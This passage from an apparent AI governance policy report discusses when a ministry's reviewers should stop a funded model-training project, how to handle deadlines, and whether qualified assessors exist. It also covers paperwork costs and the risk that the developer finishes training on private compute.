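A panel may stop refusing anything because its members know the applicants or dread the paperwork. But even a completely honest reviewer will find it harder to justify a refusal as the project goes on. Take the earlier example, in which training costs $30 million, using the model brings $25 million of benefits, and the harm is worth $10 million. The finished model is worth $15 million, so stopping makes sense only while finishing it would cost more than that:

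| Decision | Cost still to come | Value of the finished model | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | $30 million | $15 million | Refuse |
| Day 9 | $27 million | $15 million | Stop |
| Day 54 | $12 million | $15 million | Continue |

After day 45, the reviewer should let this wasteful project finish unless the tests reveal more harm than expected. At day 54, the estimate of harm would have to rise from $10 million to more than $13 million to justify stopping. Once training is over, the estimate would have to exceed $25 million. The ministry should therefore decide by day 9 whether the project is worth its cost, and use the later gates to look for new dangers.

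Deadlines can also make approval automatic. Under OpenAI's June proposal, a slow evaluator loses its chance to influence the release. If nothing could proceed without an answer, however, a slow panel could end a project without giving a reason, much as delay helped to end the SPICE test. A reasonable compromise would let training continue after a missed deadline but block publication, because the consortium can't recall published copies.

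### Reviewers without expertise

Khan warns that several methods and institutions in OpenAI's proposal do not exist yet. For example, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control and no certified profession of assessors. She suggests that government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. A national compute programme has many more recipients, but most raise more familiar questions.

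Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a survey in which only 37% of people who called themselves algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. The ministry should therefore look at what a reviewer has tested. A hospital pharmacist may be better than a general AI consultant at spotting a missing allergy, and a data lawyer can check permissions without understanding the model. ARIA's committee mixes fields in this way. Its members include a climate scientist and a professor of environmental law, according to ARIA's *Oversight and governance*.

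The ministry may not find a qualified reviewer who is free to answer some questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. It should then record the question as unanswered and decide whether to go ahead anyway. Getting a signature from someone who can't judge the evidence would be worse than leaving the question open, because the hospitals would rely on it.

### Leaving for private compute

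The paperwork is more likely to drive away small applicants than large ones. If staff time costs an assumed $60 an hour, a form that takes two working days costs about $960, roughly half the value of a 500-hour award. Spending 400 hours on reviews would cost the consortium $24,000, less than 0.1% of its grant. A large applicant with private investors has much more reason to leave over a three-month wait than over the forms.

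If outside testers objected on day 54, the consortium could also copy the partly trained model to rented machines and finish the main run there for about $10.5 million. The ministry would have withheld its hours without stopping the project. The award could prevent this by applying the same duties to any model the consortium develops from the publicly funded run, wherever it finishes training.
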